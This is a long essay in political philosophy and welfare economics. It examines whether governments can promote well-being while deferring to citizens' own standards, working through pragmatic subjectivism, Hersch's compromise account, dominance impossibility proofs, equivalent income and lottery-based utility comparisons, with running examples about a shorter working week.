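The second charge rests on a confusion between a rule for serving people and a theory of what is good for them. A caterer can serve wedding guests the dishes they ordered without believing that the best food is whatever people order. Kwarciński's first charge is partly right, because some Thomists believe that the state ought to promote the true good for everyone, and pragmatic subjectivism is incompatible with that belief. But the belief is about what governments should do, and any view on that question takes a side. Haybron and Tiberius can still be neutral about what makes a life go well.

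Their view also differs from orthodox liberal neutrality. Larmore and other neutralists ask officials to set aside disputed views of the good when they justify laws. *Calculating QALYs* explains why this is difficult even in health policy. The usual measures value a state of health by its effect on well-being, and they rely on a particular conception of well-being, such as hedonism or preference satisfaction. Officials who must justify their policies to all citizens can't appeal to a controversial conception, so it is unclear how they should value health.

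Haybron and Tiberius let officials take these conceptions into account. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to employ chaplains. An orthodox neutralist would look for a reason that doesn't depend on the value of religion, perhaps that patients who see a chaplain recover faster. A pragmatic subjectivist could say that many patients see prayer as part of a good life. And if nearly everyone in a country saw spiritual practice as part of their well-being, its government could include it in a national index, as Bhutan's does.

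But Haybron and Tiberius's test requires a policy to be justifiable to its intended beneficiaries, and the policy may affect other people too. The government could justify the 36-hour week to Miriam as a benefit by her own standard. Tom is not a beneficiary, and he bears part of the burden. The government owes him a justification too, and it can't be that the law is good for him.

### Can a standard be free of theory?

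Hersch regards pragmatic subjectivism as the most promising attempt to guide well-being policy without a theory of well-being, but thinks no such attempt can succeed. To succeed, an attempt would have to be about well-being as a whole, provide useful guidance for policy and avoid relying on any substantive theory of well-being. Hersch argues that every proposal so far fails at least one of these requirements.

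Proposals that cover only part of well-being fail the first requirement, and so does Wren-Lewis's defence of policies for psychological well-being. One could question this requirement. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that well-being means different things in different contexts, and that neither ordinary people nor social scientists are usually looking for an account of well-being as a whole. Hersch agrees that most officials don't need such an account, but insists that whoever divides the national budget needs one.

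An account of well-being can be more or less useful as a guide to policy. It can't be expected to name the single best policy, since that also depends on what each policy would do, but it should do more than rule out a few terrible ones. Hersch thinks that Daniel Hausman's proposal only rules out a few terrible policies. Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what benefits them when they know their options, judge competently and are trying to benefit themselves, and he uses platitudes about well-being to tell when these conditions hold.

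But similar platitudes can also support other evidence, such as surveys of how people feel. Suppose Tom understands the shorter week, has good judgement and votes against it for his own sake. Suppose he also answers a mood survey carefully and honestly, and it shows that he feels better when he has Fridays off. His vote and his survey answers both seem to be good evidence, but they support different laws. To decide between them, officials would need a view about whether pleasant feelings or fulfilled aims matter more, a view Hausman hoped to do without. He has continued to defend the approach, for example in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (Hausman, 2022).

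Hersch asks how officials can tell personal welfare values apart from a person's other values. Haybron and Tiberius call this a practical question and leave it for another occasion. Health and enjoyment are obviously personal welfare values, but other cases are less clear. If Tom spends his Saturdays teaching apprentices without pay, he might see this as part of a good life for him or as something he owes to the people who taught him. Hersch argues that one can't judge whether personal welfare values are good evidence of well-being without first knowing which values they are, and that identifying them seems to require a theory of well-being.

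Haybron and Tiberius reasonably reply that Tom draws the line himself. Personal welfare values are by definition the ones he sees as bearing on his own well-being, so an official can simply ask him. She and Tom need to share the idea of a life going well for the person who lives it, but she doesn't need a theory of what makes it go well. The reply works less well for people who don't think in these terms. Miriam might say that she keeps the Sabbath because God commands it and that she has never asked what she gets out of it. If the official presses her on whether it is good for her, the answer could depend on how the question is worded. This makes the line between the two sorts of value less firm than the definition suggests, though it doesn't bring in a theory of well-being.

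Haybron and Tiberius accept that people can be wrong about their own good, but argue that personal welfare values tend not to be radically mistaken, and that governments would probably do more for well-being by promoting citizens' values than by promoting their own views. Hersch's other question, which is harder to answer, is how anyone could know this. Saying that people are mostly right requires a standard to compare their values with, and a theory of well-being is the obvious candidate. If Haybron and Tiberius said instead that people are always right, they would be adopting a subjective theory and denying the objectivist view that, for instance, someone who values avoiding medical treatment may be mistaken about what is good for them.

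One possible answer is that all the major theories agree about the most important goods, and most people value these goods. People would then be mostly right about these goods whichever theory is true, and we could know this without choosing a theory. Hersch replies that if policy deals only with these goods, pragmatic subjectivism is redundant, because officials could use any of the theories and reach the same verdict. Pragmatic subjectivism is supposed to help when the theories disagree, and in those cases there is no agreement to show that people are right.

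A defender could still argue from the easy cases to the hard ones. If a witness has been right about everything you can check, you have some reason to believe her about the rest. Similarly, if people are right to value health and friendship, perhaps we should give some weight to what they think about achievement or religious observance. The inference is weak, since theorists disagree about the remaining cases partly because those cases are harder. It also gives no reason to favour Tom's view of achievement over Rosa's, as both are right about health and friendship.

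The agreement between theories is also narrower than this argument assumes. Kwarciński points out that it depends heavily on idealising people's desires. A smoker who knew and thought enough about lung cancer might want health more than cigarettes, which would bring a desire theorist closer to someone who lists health as an objective good. But a simple desire theorist counts the desire to smoke as it is, and a strict hedonist counts only pleasure and the absence of pain as ultimate goods. Theorists who agree on a list may still disagree when two goods on it conflict, as free time and pay do in the workshop.

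The charge of redundancy overlooks a government's reasons for its policies. Two governments might fund the same clinic, one because it regards health as an objective good and the other because the patients value it. If expressive subordination is a real harm, this difference matters. Kwarciński thinks that neutrality matters only if justifications do, in which case defenders of the view need more than agreement on a list. Haybron and Tiberius can accept that justifications matter and offer pragmatic subjectivism as a better justification for policies that most theories would support anyway, but they would then be claiming much less for it as a guide to what governments should do.

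*Theories of well-being and well-being policy* defends a more cautious version of Hersch's conclusion. It argues that informative judgements about whether policies make people better off frequently require a specific theory of well-being, and that policy-makers should say openly which one they are using. The word "frequently" allows for cases like the clinic, where every plausible theory gives the same answer.

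### Does respect require people to be right?

If Hersch is right that nobody can show people's values to be mostly correct, perhaps Haybron and Tiberius should drop the claim and rely on respect alone. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) gives an example that suggests they could. Bob has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive unless he has surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands the small risks and large benefits but refuses, because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. His doctor thinks it would be good for him, but she should still respect his refusal.

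In Groll's terms, Bob's will is structurally decisive, which means that it settles what the doctor may do and excludes other considerations about his good. It would be only substantially decisive if she counted his wishes as one part of what is good for him and found that they outweighed everything else. Carl also refuses the tube but is too confused to make the decision, so it is right to weigh his wishes in this second way. His surrogate might reasonably conclude that forcing surgery on him would do more harm than good.

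Bob's authority doesn't depend on his being right. When a decision is yours to make, your instruction can give me a reason to act even if I know that following it will do no good, whereas your telling me that a claim is true gives me no reason to believe it if I know it is false. In an everyday example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina judges that she is better than Ursula at choosing an educational path and steers Ursula's choice. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still resent being steered.

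So respect gives a government a strong reason not to impose benefits on people who reject them, however poor their judgement. It is less clear that respect is a reason to promote whatever people think is good for them. Suppose a man believes that severe fasting is the best thing in his life, and a minister has good evidence that it is ruining him. Respect may require her not to stop him, but it doesn't seem to require her to pay for a retreat where he can fast for longer. Paying would help him live by his values, but she would have no reason to think it would improve his well-being.

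The claim that people are mostly right is therefore more important than it looks. Without it, Haybron and Tiberius can still argue for deferring to citizens, but they can't say that deferring makes citizens better off, so their proposal no longer meets Hersch's first requirement. They could accept this and argue that a government's job is to help people live as they think best, which is an attractive view of government but not a view about promoting well-being.

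Groll's distinction raises another problem for them. If Bob's doctor does what he wants, but announces that she has weighed up his wishes and decided against the operation, Bob would be right to object that it wasn't her decision. An official who works out Tom's values from his survey answers, and then chooses a policy that serves them, is in much the same position. She has used his standard, but he has had no say in the result. In a similar example of Groll's, Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. He did, but it was only luck that her choice matched his wishes.

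If respect requires giving people a say, consulting data about their values isn't enough. *Respecting the subject in subjective wellbeing public policy* (2022) criticises most proposals for well-being policy on roughly these grounds, because they adopt the perspective of a social planner, with dispassionate experts deciding what counts as good policy. It proposes a "citizen perspective" instead. According to a Bennett School summary (2021) of the same proposal, citizens should help define and measure well-being, and make the final decisions, through participation and deliberation. A meeting in the workshop would let Tom explain what the bench means to him, and might lead to an arrangement that no survey would have suggested.

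It would not make everyone's will decisive. Bob's refusal can settle his treatment because the treatment is mainly his affair, but Tom and Miriam want different laws, so their wills can't both be decisive. Groll discusses a case with many people, but they all agree. Eleanor, who owns a company, asks her employees whether the cafeteria should ban trans fats, and they all say no. She imposes the ban anyway, purely for their own good. Groll expects many people to find this unjustified, but thinks few would object if she were trying to reduce the company's health-care costs. Few might object, likewise, to a minister who shortens the working week to create jobs.

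### Hersch's compromise

Hersch drops the requirement to avoid theories of well-being and instead tries to rely on all of them as evenly as possible. He proposes that policy treat well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences that a person approves of and that aren't based on illusion. He claims only that this definition is a useful compromise, not that it is true.

He derives it using an idea from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos thought that a scientific research programme has a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they revise when they meet contrary evidence. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation belonged to a hard core, while assumptions about the shape of the planets belonged to the belt. Hersch treats theories of well-being in the same way. If you point out to a desire theorist that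 people sometimes want food they are allergic to, she can switch from actual desires to informed ones and keep the central idea. Hersch removes these refinements and looks for a single commitment at the core of each family of theories:

- Experience, for theories on which well-being is a state of mind: only a person's experiences can be part of their well-being.
- Endorsement, for preference and desire theories: only states that the person endorses can be part of it.
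- Existence, for objective list theories: only things that actually occur can be part of it.

Existence, the condition for list theories, was the hardest to find. "Only what is objectively good for someone" would fit all of these theories, but it is circular, since people disagree about what is objectively good. "Only excellences" would fit Aristotle's followers but leave out Sen's capabilities and lists like Arneson's, which don't depend on excellence. Combining the three remaining conditions gives endorsed veridical experiences. Hersch compares this to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. One likes basketball because it has a ball, another likes tennis because there is no physical contact, and the third likes relay races because they are a team sport, so they could all watch volleyball.

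The comparison with sport makes the compromise look better than it is. Each friend gets what he or she likes most about sport, but a theory of well-being also covers what is sufficient for a benefit, and the three conditions cover only what is necessary. Miriam might find a day of fasting unpleasant but deeply worthwhile. It is an experience, she endorses it and it really happens, so it could count towards her well-being on Hersch's account. A hedonist would say that the unpleasantness makes it bad for her. Conversely, a pleasure that Tom regards as a waste of time wouldn't count, although a hedonist would say that it benefits him.

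Hedonists could also object to the word "veridical", as could Richard Kraut, who holds that only the quality of our experience matters to how our lives are going. As Theunissen explains, Kraut must deny that it matters whether your friends actually care about you, or whether anyone reads the work you gave your best years to. Someone with this view would see no reason for policy to disregard a comforting illusion.

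Desire theorists have a different complaint. Suppose a scientist wants above all to cure a disease, and her work leads to a cure, but she never finds out. Many desire theorists would say that her life went better because of the cure, but on the compromise it did nothing for her. Hersch finds this reasonable, and he has some support from James Griffin, who worried that people's desires extend to things far too remote to affect their well-being, and from T. M. Scanlon, who thought it implausible that we could owe it to someone to change the colour of Uranus in the distant future. But the cure is much more central to the scientist's life than the colour of Uranus is.

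Defenders of objective lists seem to fare worst. The endorsement condition rules out their main claim, that some goods benefit people who don't want them. On this account, Doualy, who dutifully learned medieval Japanese history but never cared about it, gains nothing from her knowledge. In return, objective list theorists get the condition that benefits must be real, which most desire theorists already accept. Hersch himself notes a related problem. If nothing can be good for you without your endorsement, nobody can do you good against your will, yet many people would say that taking a reluctant child to the doctor does the child good.

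The existence condition also rules out less than Hersch wants. He says it excludes experience machines, but someone on the machine really does have the experience of writing a novel, even though there is no novel. To exclude the machine, the condition has to require that what the person experiences is real. The word "veridical" suggests this requirement, but it creates a serious problem in Miriam's case. She experiences the Sabbath as time with God, and whether this experience is veridical depends on whether God exists. An official who applied the account strictly would have to answer that question before she could say whether the free afternoon benefits Miriam. The official could avoid it by counting only the meal, the rest and the company, which are certainly real. But then the government would value the Sabbath for everything except what Miriam thinks matters most about it, which is close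 to the expressive subordination that Haybron and Tiberius wanted to prevent.

Hersch expects compromise to be easier in policy than in philosophy, because policy deals with a narrower range of cases. He may be right, but his account gives little guidance about the working week. Tom experiences his pleasant Fridays and mildly endorses them. If he kept the hours at the bench that he loses, he would experience those too, and endorse them strongly. Both count, but the account doesn't determine which counts for more. Hersch acknowledges that no existing measure fits his account especially well, and speculates that the best one would be an index with a component for each of the three conditions.

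Kwarciński proposes a hybrid index of a similar kind, though with two components. One is a person's happiness or life satisfaction, S, and the other is their quality of life according to a list of objective goods, Q. Their well-being is whichever is lower:

$$\text{HWB} = \min(S, Q)$$

Someone with S = 5 and Q = 9 has a well-being of 5, so the government can't tell a dissatisfied person that she is doing well just because she has everything on the list. Someone with S = 4 and Q = 3 has a well-being of 3, so the government can't ignore bad conditions just because people have got used to them. But if the second person's S rose from 4 to 9 while his conditions stayed the same, his well-being would still be 3, which Rosa would find very hard to accept. Taking the lower number also makes sense only if the two scales match, so that a 5 for satisfaction really is worse than a 9 for quality of life.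 Someone has to decide how they match, and the people whose lives the index measures may not agree.

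## Comparing people who hold different standards

Officials could have a complete record of how Rosa, Tom and Miriam rank the two working weeks and still not know whether Tom loses more than Rosa gains, or whether he is already worse off than she is. To answer either question, they have to compare one person's well-being with another's.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison ranks one person's situation against another's, as when we judge that almost anyone reading philosophy today is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. A unit comparison ranks one person's gain or loss against another's. If Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman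 argue that any sane way of evaluating large-scale policy needs at least one of these kinds of comparison. A government needs unit comparisons to maximize total well-being and level comparisons to put the worst off first.

Some economists have tried to avoid such comparisons. They approve of a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Suppose Rosa would pay £30 a week for her free afternoon and Tom would pay £20 to keep his hours at the bench. Between the two of them, the shorter week passes the test. But as Greaves and Lederman point out, this amounts to assuming that an extra pound adds the same amount to everyone's well-being, however rich or poor they are. If Rosa has savings and Tom is behind with the rent, his £20 may matter more than her £30.

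Deferring to each citizen's own standard doesn't tell a government how to compare one citizen's well-being with another's. If officials defer to Tom about his life and to Rosa about hers, they get two separate rankings of situations from worse to better, and no way to tell which place on Tom's ranking matches a given place on Rosa's. A hedonist could in principle compare how much pleasure the two of them feel, and someone who believes in an objective list of goods could compare their health and friendships. A government that defers to each person's own standard can use neither measure.

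### Why having more of everything is not enough

If one person has more of every good than another, the first seems to be at least as well off, whatever either of them values. This rule is called dominance. Amartya Sen endorsed a version of it, and it looks neutral because officials can apply it without deciding how much health is worth in money or free time.

Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, show that dominance conflicts with deference. Their simplest proof assumes that a given bundle of goods is worth the same to anyone who has it. Let *x* be the bundle that a worker gets under the 40-hour week and *y* the bundle under the 36-hour week. Let *i* be Tom, who is better off with *x*, and *j* be Rosa, who is better off with *y*. Writing (*x*, *i*) for Tom's situation when he has *x*, we get:

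$$(x,j) \sim (x,i) \succ (y,i) \sim (y,j) \succ (x,j)$$

Rosa on the long week is as well off as Tom on the long week, because they have the same bundle. Tom is better off on the long week than on the short one. Tom on the short week is as well off as Rosa on the short week, again because they have the same bundle, and Rosa is better off on the short week than on the long one. So Rosa is better off on the long week than she is on the long week, which is impossible. The proof requires only that two people disagree about one pair of bundles.

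Dominance can be stated without assuming that a bundle is worth the same to everyone, by applying it only when one person has more than another. But Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found that this weaker rule also conflicts with even a minimal respect for differences between people's evaluations. As Tungodden and Vallentyne state the result, no transitive and continuous ranking can satisfy both. Transitivity means that if A is at least as well off as B, and B as C, then A is at least as well off as C. Continuity means that a sufficiently small change in the bundles doesn't reverse a clear preference. Tungodden and Vallentyne then prove a conflict for a still weaker rule, which applies only when one person has more of *every* good and implies only that this person is at least as well off.

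A numerical example makes their proof easy to follow. Suppose apples and oranges are the only goods. Iris cares more about apples and Jack more about oranges, though each likes both.

1. Iris is better off with 40 apples and 20 oranges than with 20 apples and 40 oranges.
2. By dominance, Iris with 20 apples and 40 oranges is at least as well off as Jack with 19 apples and 39 oranges.
3. Jack prefers 20 apples and 40 oranges to 40 apples and 20 oranges. His preference survives a small change, so he is also better off with 19 apples and 39 oranges than with 41 apples and 21 oranges.
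4. By dominance, Jack with 41 apples and 21 oranges is at least as well off as Iris with 40 apples and 20 oranges.

The last situation is the one we started with, so Iris is once more better off than herself.

One could avoid the contradiction by rejecting continuity. If someone holds that even the smallest improvement in health outweighs any amount of money, for example, small changes can overturn a preference. Tungodden and Vallentyne find this implausible as a general account of how well off people are. It is less implausible as a description of Miriam, who may think that no amount of money makes up for breaking the Sabbath. But dominance still leads to a contradiction in her case, because the proof requires continuity only for Jack. The contradiction arises whenever two people disagree and at least one of them is willing to make ordinary trade-offs.

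Dominance also gives the wrong answer in some cases, at least for anyone who wants to defer to people's own standards. In Tungodden and Vallentyne's example, one person has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost only about apples. The other has 99 oranges and no apples and cares almost only about oranges. Dominance implies that the apple lover is at least as well off, even though she has hardly any of what she wants and he has plenty.

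The rule seemed neutral because everyone agrees that they themselves would be better off with more. But that agreement doesn't settle comparisons between people who hold different standards. The orange lover would happily accept an extra orange and an apple, yet it doesn't follow that he would be better off as a person who has them and cares only about apples. Sen hoped that judgements shared by everyone could take us "quite a distance" in comparing people. Tungodden and Vallentyne reply that these judgements take us too far, because they lead directly to dominance.

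The same difficulty arises for a single person choosing a car. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, use an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A buyer always prefers a car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When the two qualities conflict, he gives more weight to comfort if he is comparing two Mercedes and more weight to style if he is comparing two Bentleys. So he prefers a comfortable Mercedes to a stylish Mercedes, the stylish Mercedes to a Bentley that is slightly worse in both respects, and that Bentley to a more comfortable but less stylish Bentley. But if the last Bentley is slightly better in both respects than the comfortable Mercedes, he prefers it to that Mercedes, so his preferences form a cycle. When officials compare citizens, a person's standard has the same effect as the car's make, because it changes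 how much each good counts.

This affects redistribution too. A transfer from someone who has more of every good to someone who has less seems fair. *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) shows that once people's preferences differ even minimally, principles that favor such transfers conflict with the Pareto principle, which counts any change that everyone prefers as an improvement. A government that always approved of such transfers, and ranked outcomes consistently, would sometimes have to reject a change that everyone wanted.

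Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that the standard versions of Rawls's primary goods, Ronald Dworkin's equal resources and Sen's capabilities must all be rejected. They reject Rawls's version too quickly. He uses his list to compare the means people have for building their lives, and he could deny that such comparisons should follow each person's view of their own well-being. But officials could then count a change as a gain for Tom and everyone else, even if each of them regarded it as a loss for themselves.

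### Neutrality between mirror images

Tungodden and Vallentyne keep deference but replace dominance with a different idea of neutrality. Suppose that for Iris one extra apple is worth two extra oranges, while for Jack one extra orange is worth two extra apples. If Iris has one apple and two oranges, and Jack has two apples and one orange, each has one of the fruit they care about more and two of the other. Tungodden and Vallentyne argue that a neutral state should count them as equally well off, because swapping apples and oranges would turn Iris's situation into Jack's.

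It can then make some further comparisons. Suppose Iris has four apples and two oranges. The mirror image of her bundle, for Jack, is two apples and four oranges. If Jack has three apples and five oranges, he has more of both than the mirror image, so he is better off than Iris even though he has fewer apples. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that rankings of this kind are consistent with deference, transitivity and continuity.

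Very few people have preferences that mirror each other. For Tom's to mirror Rosa's, he would have to trade time at the bench against free time exactly as she trades free time against time at the bench. Some goods can't switch roles like this at all. Free time can't play the role in one person's life that income plays in another's, because a week has only 168 hours and income has no fixed limit. When two people's preferences don't match in this way, the theory yields no direct comparison between them. Tungodden and Vallentyne call this "radical incompleteness" and doubt that liberals can repair it without giving something up. Officials could compare everyone by a single reference set of preferences, but then they would no longer be deferring to anyone whose preferences differ from it.

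They could instead choose a reference bundle and ask each person how many copies of it would be as good as what they have. This respects each person's own ranking, but no single bundle is neutral for every pair of mirror images. In the first of the two examples, Iris and Jack each score 4/3 with a reference of one apple and one orange. With a reference of two apples and one orange, Jack scores 1 and Iris 0.8, so one apple and one orange is the right reference for this pair. For another pair, whose preferences mirror each other only if you count apples two at a time, the right reference would be two apples and one orange.

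### Equivalent income

Many welfare economists accept that they have to choose a reference and try to choose a good one. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, review the main methods. They describe a person's life by a bundle of attributes, such as income, health and leisure, together with that person's preferences. Two principles guide the methods. First, two people with the same attributes and the same preferences are equally well off. This is plausible only if the list of attributes leaves out nothing that matters. The second is the deference principle:

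$$w(a,R) \geq w(a^*,R) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \, R \, a^*$$

Here *w* is the number that measures a person's well-being, *a* and *a\** are two bundles, and *a R a\** means that someone with preferences *R* finds *a* at least as good as *a\**.

Adler and Decancq defend deference by appealing to autonomy, much as Haybron and Tiberius do, but they extend the argument to comparisons between two people. If Philippe and Stacey have the same preferences, and by those preferences his bundle is better than hers, the planner shouldn't count Stacey as better off. Autonomy seems less relevant here, since Philippe has authority over his own life but not over how it compares with Stacey's. Still, it would be odd for a planner to contradict them both.

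Deferring to people's preferences requires a value judgement, because some preferences are inconsistent, rest on false news stories, or are sadistic. Adler and Decancq allow officials to "launder" preferences before using them, and say that how much to launder is a matter for normative debate. Once preferences have been laundered, the principle of deference settles every comparison between people who have the same preferences, but not comparisons between people whose preferences differ.

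Equivalent income is the best-known way to compare the well-being of people who hold different standards. Officials choose a reference level for every good other than income, for example perfect health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with those reference levels, they would find exactly as good as their actual situation. If someone with a bad back earns £30,000 and would find £22,000 with perfect health just as good, their equivalent income is £22,000, and the £8,000 difference is what they would pay to be healthy. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, propose the measure as an alternative to satisfaction scores, which can conflict with people's judgements about their own lives.

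Suppose Ann and Ben each have an income of 100 and a health score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect health. Ann cares a lot about her health and Ben cares much less. For each of them,

$$\text{equivalent income} = \text{income} \times \left(\frac{\text{health}}{\text{reference health}}\right)^{a}$$

where *a* is 1 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. Their scores depend on the reference:

| Reference health | Ann | Ben | Worse off |
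|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect health) | 50 | 84 | Ann |
| 0.5 (their actual health) | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 0.25 (very poor health) | 200 | 119 | Ben |

If the reference is perfect health, officials ask how much income Ann and Ben would give up to be well. Ann would give up half her income and Ben only 16, so Ann is worse off. If the reference is very poor health, officials ask how much extra income each would need to accept being sicker. Ann would need 100 more and Ben only 19 more, so by this measure Ann is much better off. Ann and Ben are the same in both cases, and both calculations fully respect their preferences. A government that wanted to help the worse off of the two would give money to Ann in the first case and to Ben in the second.

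Equivalent income also breaks the dominance rule. If Ann's income rose to 110 and her health to 0.55, she would have more of both goods than Ben. But with perfect health as the reference, she would score 60.5 and Ben would still score 84. Given the proofs above, any measure that defers to people will produce some results like this.

A limited form of dominance does survive. If two people are both at the reference level of health, the one with more income is better off, whatever their preferences. Fleurbaey's *Well-being measurement and fairness* reports a theorem that dominance can hold only along a single path of this kind. To see why, suppose officials let income settle every comparison between two people who are both in perfect health or both in very poor health. Ann's situation is as good for her as perfect health with an income of 50, and Ben's is as good for him as perfect health with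 84, so Ann is worse off than Ben. But her situation is also as good for her as very poor health with 200, and his is as good for him as very poor health with 119, so by this comparison she is better off than him.

### Arguments for a reference

Adler and Decancq give an argument from Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert for using perfect health as the reference level. At the reference level, officials compare people by income alone, so they should choose a level at which it seems acceptable to ignore people's preferences about health. If Ann and Ben were both perfectly healthy, it would be strange to call Ann worse off because she *would* mind being ill more than Ben would, but it wouldn't be strange if both were ill, because she would then be suffering something she minds a great deal.

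This is a good argument, and it gives officials a reason to prefer the first row of the table to the last. It also seems neutral in its justification, since it doesn't assume that Ann's concern for her health is wiser than Ben's relative indifference. Ben could complain about the effect, because people like him will tend to come second when the government helps the sick, but he can't say that the government has judged his way of life inferior.

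The argument depends on a level that nearly everyone regards as unproblematic, and there is no such level for working hours. Rosa would like a short week and Tom a long one. Adler and Decancq mention a proposal to use the level each person finds best as that person's reference. Suppose Tom's ideal is 40 hours and Rosa's is 30. Under the present law, Tom's equivalent income is the same as his pay, while Rosa's is lower than her pay, because she would accept less money for a shorter week. Officials can now compare the two, and Rosa is worse off by this measure. But the comparison assumes that two people who earn the same and work their ideal hours are equally well off. Rosa might reply that Tom is luckier than she is if his ideal is to spend all week being paid to do what he loves.

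Fleurbaey also suggests using an average path of development as the reference, because this makes comparisons depend as little as possible on people's preferences. When the reference is close to how people actually live, as in the middle row of the table, their equivalent incomes are close to their actual incomes, whatever they care about. This helps an official who doesn't know people's preferences very well, but it is a weaker answer to Ann, who wants the government to take account of how much her illness matters to her.

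Other references suit particular purposes. In a study of poverty, the reference could be a bundle that sits exactly on the poverty line for every good. *On the Measurement of Well-Being with Reference Consumption* (Maniquet and Moramarco, 2022) considers that bundle, an index of what a household needs, and the average consumption of the group with which someone may fairly compare themselves. It also discusses an older version of equivalent income, the amount of money a person would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as they are now. Maniquet and Moramarco say the question of how to choose those prices "remains largely unanswered". The choice matters because, as Adler and Decancq note, setting a good's reference price below its market price lowers the measured well-being of people who have a lot of it. Goods such as political freedom have no market price to start from.

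Miriam's case raises a harder problem for any reference. Suppose she has to work on Friday afternoons and would accept any income, however small, to have them free. If the reference includes a free Friday afternoon, no positive income is low enough to match her present situation. By this measure she is worse off than almost anyone in the country, including the destitute. Officials could avoid this by leaving Friday afternoons out of the reference, but that would exclude what she cares about most.

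### From who is worse off to who gains more

Even a good reference is mainly useful for identifying who is worse off, and it is less clear that officials can use it to measure how much people gain. With perfect health as the reference, each extra pound of income adds 84p to Ben's equivalent income and 50p to Ann's. A government that wanted the largest total equivalent income would therefore give its money to Ben, although the same measure ranks him as better off. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised a problem of this kind in 1988, and their criticism did much to discourage economists from using such measures.

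Adler and Decancq describe three responses. Blackorby and Donaldson themselves concluded that the approach was flawed. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded that governments should give absolute priority to the worst off, since every transfer from richer people to poorer ones counts as an improvement only under this rule. Kristof Bosmans and colleagues questioned whether a government should approve of every such transfer, because some move goods from a person who values them greatly to one who hardly values them. The last response is persuasive for goods like opera tickets but less so for money, which Ann can spend on whatever she likes.

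Equal increases in equivalent income need not be equal increases in well-being. Paul Samuelson, who helped to develop the version based on reference prices, called adding up the results a "perversion". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives an example of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up these money measures favours one reform, while adding up utilities that share a common unit favours the other.

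Officials can still use equivalent income without treating it as a direct measure of gains. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalent Income and Fair Evaluation of Health Care*, use it to help set distributional weights, which make benefits to some people count more than benefits to others in a cost–benefit analysis. They tried this in a pilot survey. The weights also depend on how strongly a government wants to favour the worse off, which is a further value judgement.

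### Choices between lotteries

The other main method measures how much better one situation is than another by asking what risks a person would take to get it. The best situation Rosa might face has a utility of 1, and the worst has a utility of 0. If she finds the 36-hour week just as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the 36-hour week has a utility of 0.7 for her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, numbers like these represent all of those choices.

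The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Rosa's choices would fit just as well if the best situation scored 500 and the worst 100. Adler and Decancq therefore write a person's well-being as

$$w(a,R) = s \cdot u_R(a) + t$$

where *u* is the utility taken from the person's choices between lotteries, and *s* and *t* are scaling factors. People with different preferences can have different scaling factors, as long as *s* is positive.

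Two assumptions lead to this formula. The first is that the planner defers to people's preferences about lotteries too, so if Philippe prefers one gamble over possible lives to another, the planner should agree that it is better for him. The second is that the planner is neutral about risks to well-being itself, so an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being is as good as no gamble. Adler and Decancq find the second assumption intuitively plausible, but it is a value judgement, and someone who thinks that avoiding a terrible life matters more than reaching an excellent one could reject it.

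A larger judgement goes into the scaling factors. In Adler and Decancq's example, one set of lottery preferences gives three situations utilities of 1, 3 and 5, and another gives them 1, 5 and 4. Suppose the first set belongs to Rosa and the second to Tom, and consider two choices of scale:

| Situation | Rosa (multiply by 50) | Tom (unchanged) | Rosa (unchanged) | Tom (add 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
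| A | 50 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 150 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 250 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

On the first scale, Rosa is better off than Tom in every situation, and she gains 100 from a move from A to B while he gains 4. On the second, Tom is better off in every situation and gains twice as much as she does from the same move. Both scales fit every choice either of them would make, so officials can't learn from those choices which scale is right, however many lotteries they offer.

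Adler proposes fixing the scales with two bundles, one high and one low, chosen so that people with the same bundle count as equally well off whatever their preferences. The low bundle is fairly easy to imagine, perhaps as constant pain and destitution, but the high one is harder. Wealth, health and plenty of leisure might be close to the best life for Rosa, while Tom would want a craft and Miriam a congregation. Adding both to the bundle wouldn't make it equally good for everyone, since Rosa might have no use for either.

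Caradonna and Raines ask when people's utilities have a unit in common. In their simplest case, everyone's utility rises by exactly one whenever they receive one more unit of some good, no matter how much of anything they already have. That good then provides the common unit. They extend the idea to abstract "virtual commodities" and show that three well-known methods each amount to adding up utilities in a common unit. The first adds up people's lottery utilities, as John Harsanyi proposed. The second rescales them so that everyone's range is the same before adding them up. The third, named after John Nash, in effect adds up their logarithms. If preferences over lotteries are sufficiently varied, every valid way of adding up comparable utilities is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

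This greatly narrows the choice, but the remaining options can rank policies differently, and Caradonna and Raines say that picking one requires further economic or normative considerations. They also don't claim that a common unit measures what people feel. Their result gives the conditions under which a planner can consistently treat two people's gains as quantities on the same scale, but it doesn't show whether Tom's unit matters as much to his life as Rosa's does to hers.

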